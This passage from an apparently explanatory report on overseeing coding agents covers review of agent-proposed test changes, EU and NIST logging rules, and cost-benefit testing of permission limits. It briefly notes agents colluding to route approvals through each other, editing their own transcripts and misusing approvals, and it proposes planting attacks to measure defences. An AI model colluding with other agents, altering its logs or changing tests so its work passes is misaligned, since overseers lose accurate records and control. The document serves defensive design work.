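2. The record-keeper runs the fix against both versions of the test and logs both results. It also runs the original, unrepaired code against the new version, to show whether the new test still detects the bug.
3. A developer compares the change with the company's rounding rule and accepts or rejects it.
4. An approval covers the hash of the new test file and works once, as in Jing's system.
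5. The record-keeper installs the new test, keeps the old one and repeats the official run. The receipt includes the hash of the new test and a reference to the approval.

If nobody answers, the old test still applies and the agent can end the job by reporting the conflict. A second agent could do the reviewing, but Jing cites a warning that agents can get around the separation by routing approvals through each other, so the first agent must not be able to instruct the reviewer or write to its settings.

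Mistakes in the log need no editing at all. The record-keeper adds a correction that refers to the faulty entry, and both remain visible.

This procedure takes up a developer's time and delays the fix until the developer responds. The burden is small for a company whose tests are rarely wrong. If agents propose changes on every job, the developer will be flooded with requests as before, and the company should probably repair its tests first.

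### What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" systems but has few rules on protecting the logs. These systems are used either in sensitive areas such as hiring (listed in Annex III) or as safety components of certain regulated products (covered by Annex I). A coding agent that fixes invoices probably belongs to neither group.

According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The full text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* sets minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data. It doesn't require the logs to be tamper-evident or written by someone independent of the system.

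*Article 19* (activeMind.legal) requires companies that provide high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. *Article 26* (European Commission) requires the same of companies that use these systems.

None of these duties apply yet. The European Union had planned to start them on 2 August 2026 but postponed them, partly because the necessary standards were late. They will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, only one of the planned standards, on quality management, had appeared.

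In the United States, NIST's catalogue SP 800-53 comes closer to what an agent's records need. Federal agencies use it to select security controls for their systems, and other organisations can adopt it voluntarily. Three of its controls are relevant here:

- AC-5, *separation of duties*, requires an organisation to identify duties that different people should hold and to set access rights accordingly. It refers to individuals, so the organisation has to decide for itself to treat an agent as one of the parties.
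- AU-9, *protection of audit information*, requires protection of logs and logging tools against unauthorised access, modification and deletion. An agent running under a developer's account may have permission to edit its transcript, so the organisation first has to withdraw that permission. Optional enhancements include write-once media and storage on a separate system.
- AU-10, *non-repudiation*, requires irrefutable evidence that a person, or a process acting for one, performed certain actions. The organisation chooses which actions.

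NIST has proposed versions of its controls for AI systems, including single agents and groups of agents, according to its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends more than the AI Act requires. Under its auditability principle, developers should log an agent's inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, and companies that deploy agents should protect the logs and make them tamper-evident. Its companion report describes regulators as converging on tamper-evident logs, although Article 12 of the AI Act doesn't require them.

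| Rule | Requires logging? | Requires protection from alteration? | Requires independence from the actor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Yes | No | No |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Requires companies to keep the logs | Only in that companies must not delete them early | No |
| NIST AC-5 | No | No | Yes, between people's duties |
| NIST AU-9 | No, other controls do | Yes | Only in some enhancements |
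| NIST AU-10 | Requires evidence of chosen actions | Indirectly, since the evidence must be irrefutable | No |
| Singapore Consensus | Recommends it | Recommends it | Not explicitly |

A company could therefore meet Article 12 with a log that its agent can rewrite. None of these rules requires outside services to sign receipts either, so those services still have little reason to.

### Measuring whether a restriction is worthwhile

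A company can settle the question for a particular task by randomly assigning similar jobs to broad or narrow permissions and comparing the results. Yan's study is a useful model because it measured the harmful actions blocked, the required work completed, the number of prompts and the total time people spent. For coding jobs, hidden tests and later customer complaints can reveal which accepted fixes were wrong.

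Let *D* be the fall in the share of jobs that end with the company accepting a wrong fix, and *L* the average loss from each one. Let *S* be the fall in the share of jobs that end with a real fix, *V* the value of each fix, and *C* the extra cost per job of staff time, delay and maintenance. The restriction is worthwhile if

*D* × *L* > *S* × *V* + *C*

Suppose a wrong fix costs £2,000, a real one is worth £300, and the restriction adds £2 of staff time per job. Suppose it also lowers the share of real fixes from 60% to 53%, a drop roughly equal to the proportion of work that Jing's system refused. The restriction then costs £23 per job, of which £21 is lost fixes and £2 is staff time. It is worth having if it cuts wrong fixes from 5% of jobs to 1%, which saves £80 per job, but not if it cuts them only to 4%, which saves £20.

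Telling a 5% rate from a 1% rate takes about 280 jobs in each group for the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company should also test restrictions separately where it can. Jing's check on the exact bytes of a file stopped no additional disguised attacks, but with it, the system blocked 90% of attempts to misuse an approval, up from 61%. A test with only one kind of attack would have made either this check or the sandbox look useless.

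A few hundred ordinary jobs are unlikely to include a rare disaster, so the company can instead plant attacks in a copy of its system and measure how many each set-up stops. It can then work out how often real attacks would have to occur for the restriction to pay for itself. If a wiped customer database would cost £1 million and the restriction costs £23 per job, the restriction breaks even if it prevents one such loss in about 43,000 jobs. The company can also test its human reviewers with planted requests, provided these arrive among the usual number of real ones.
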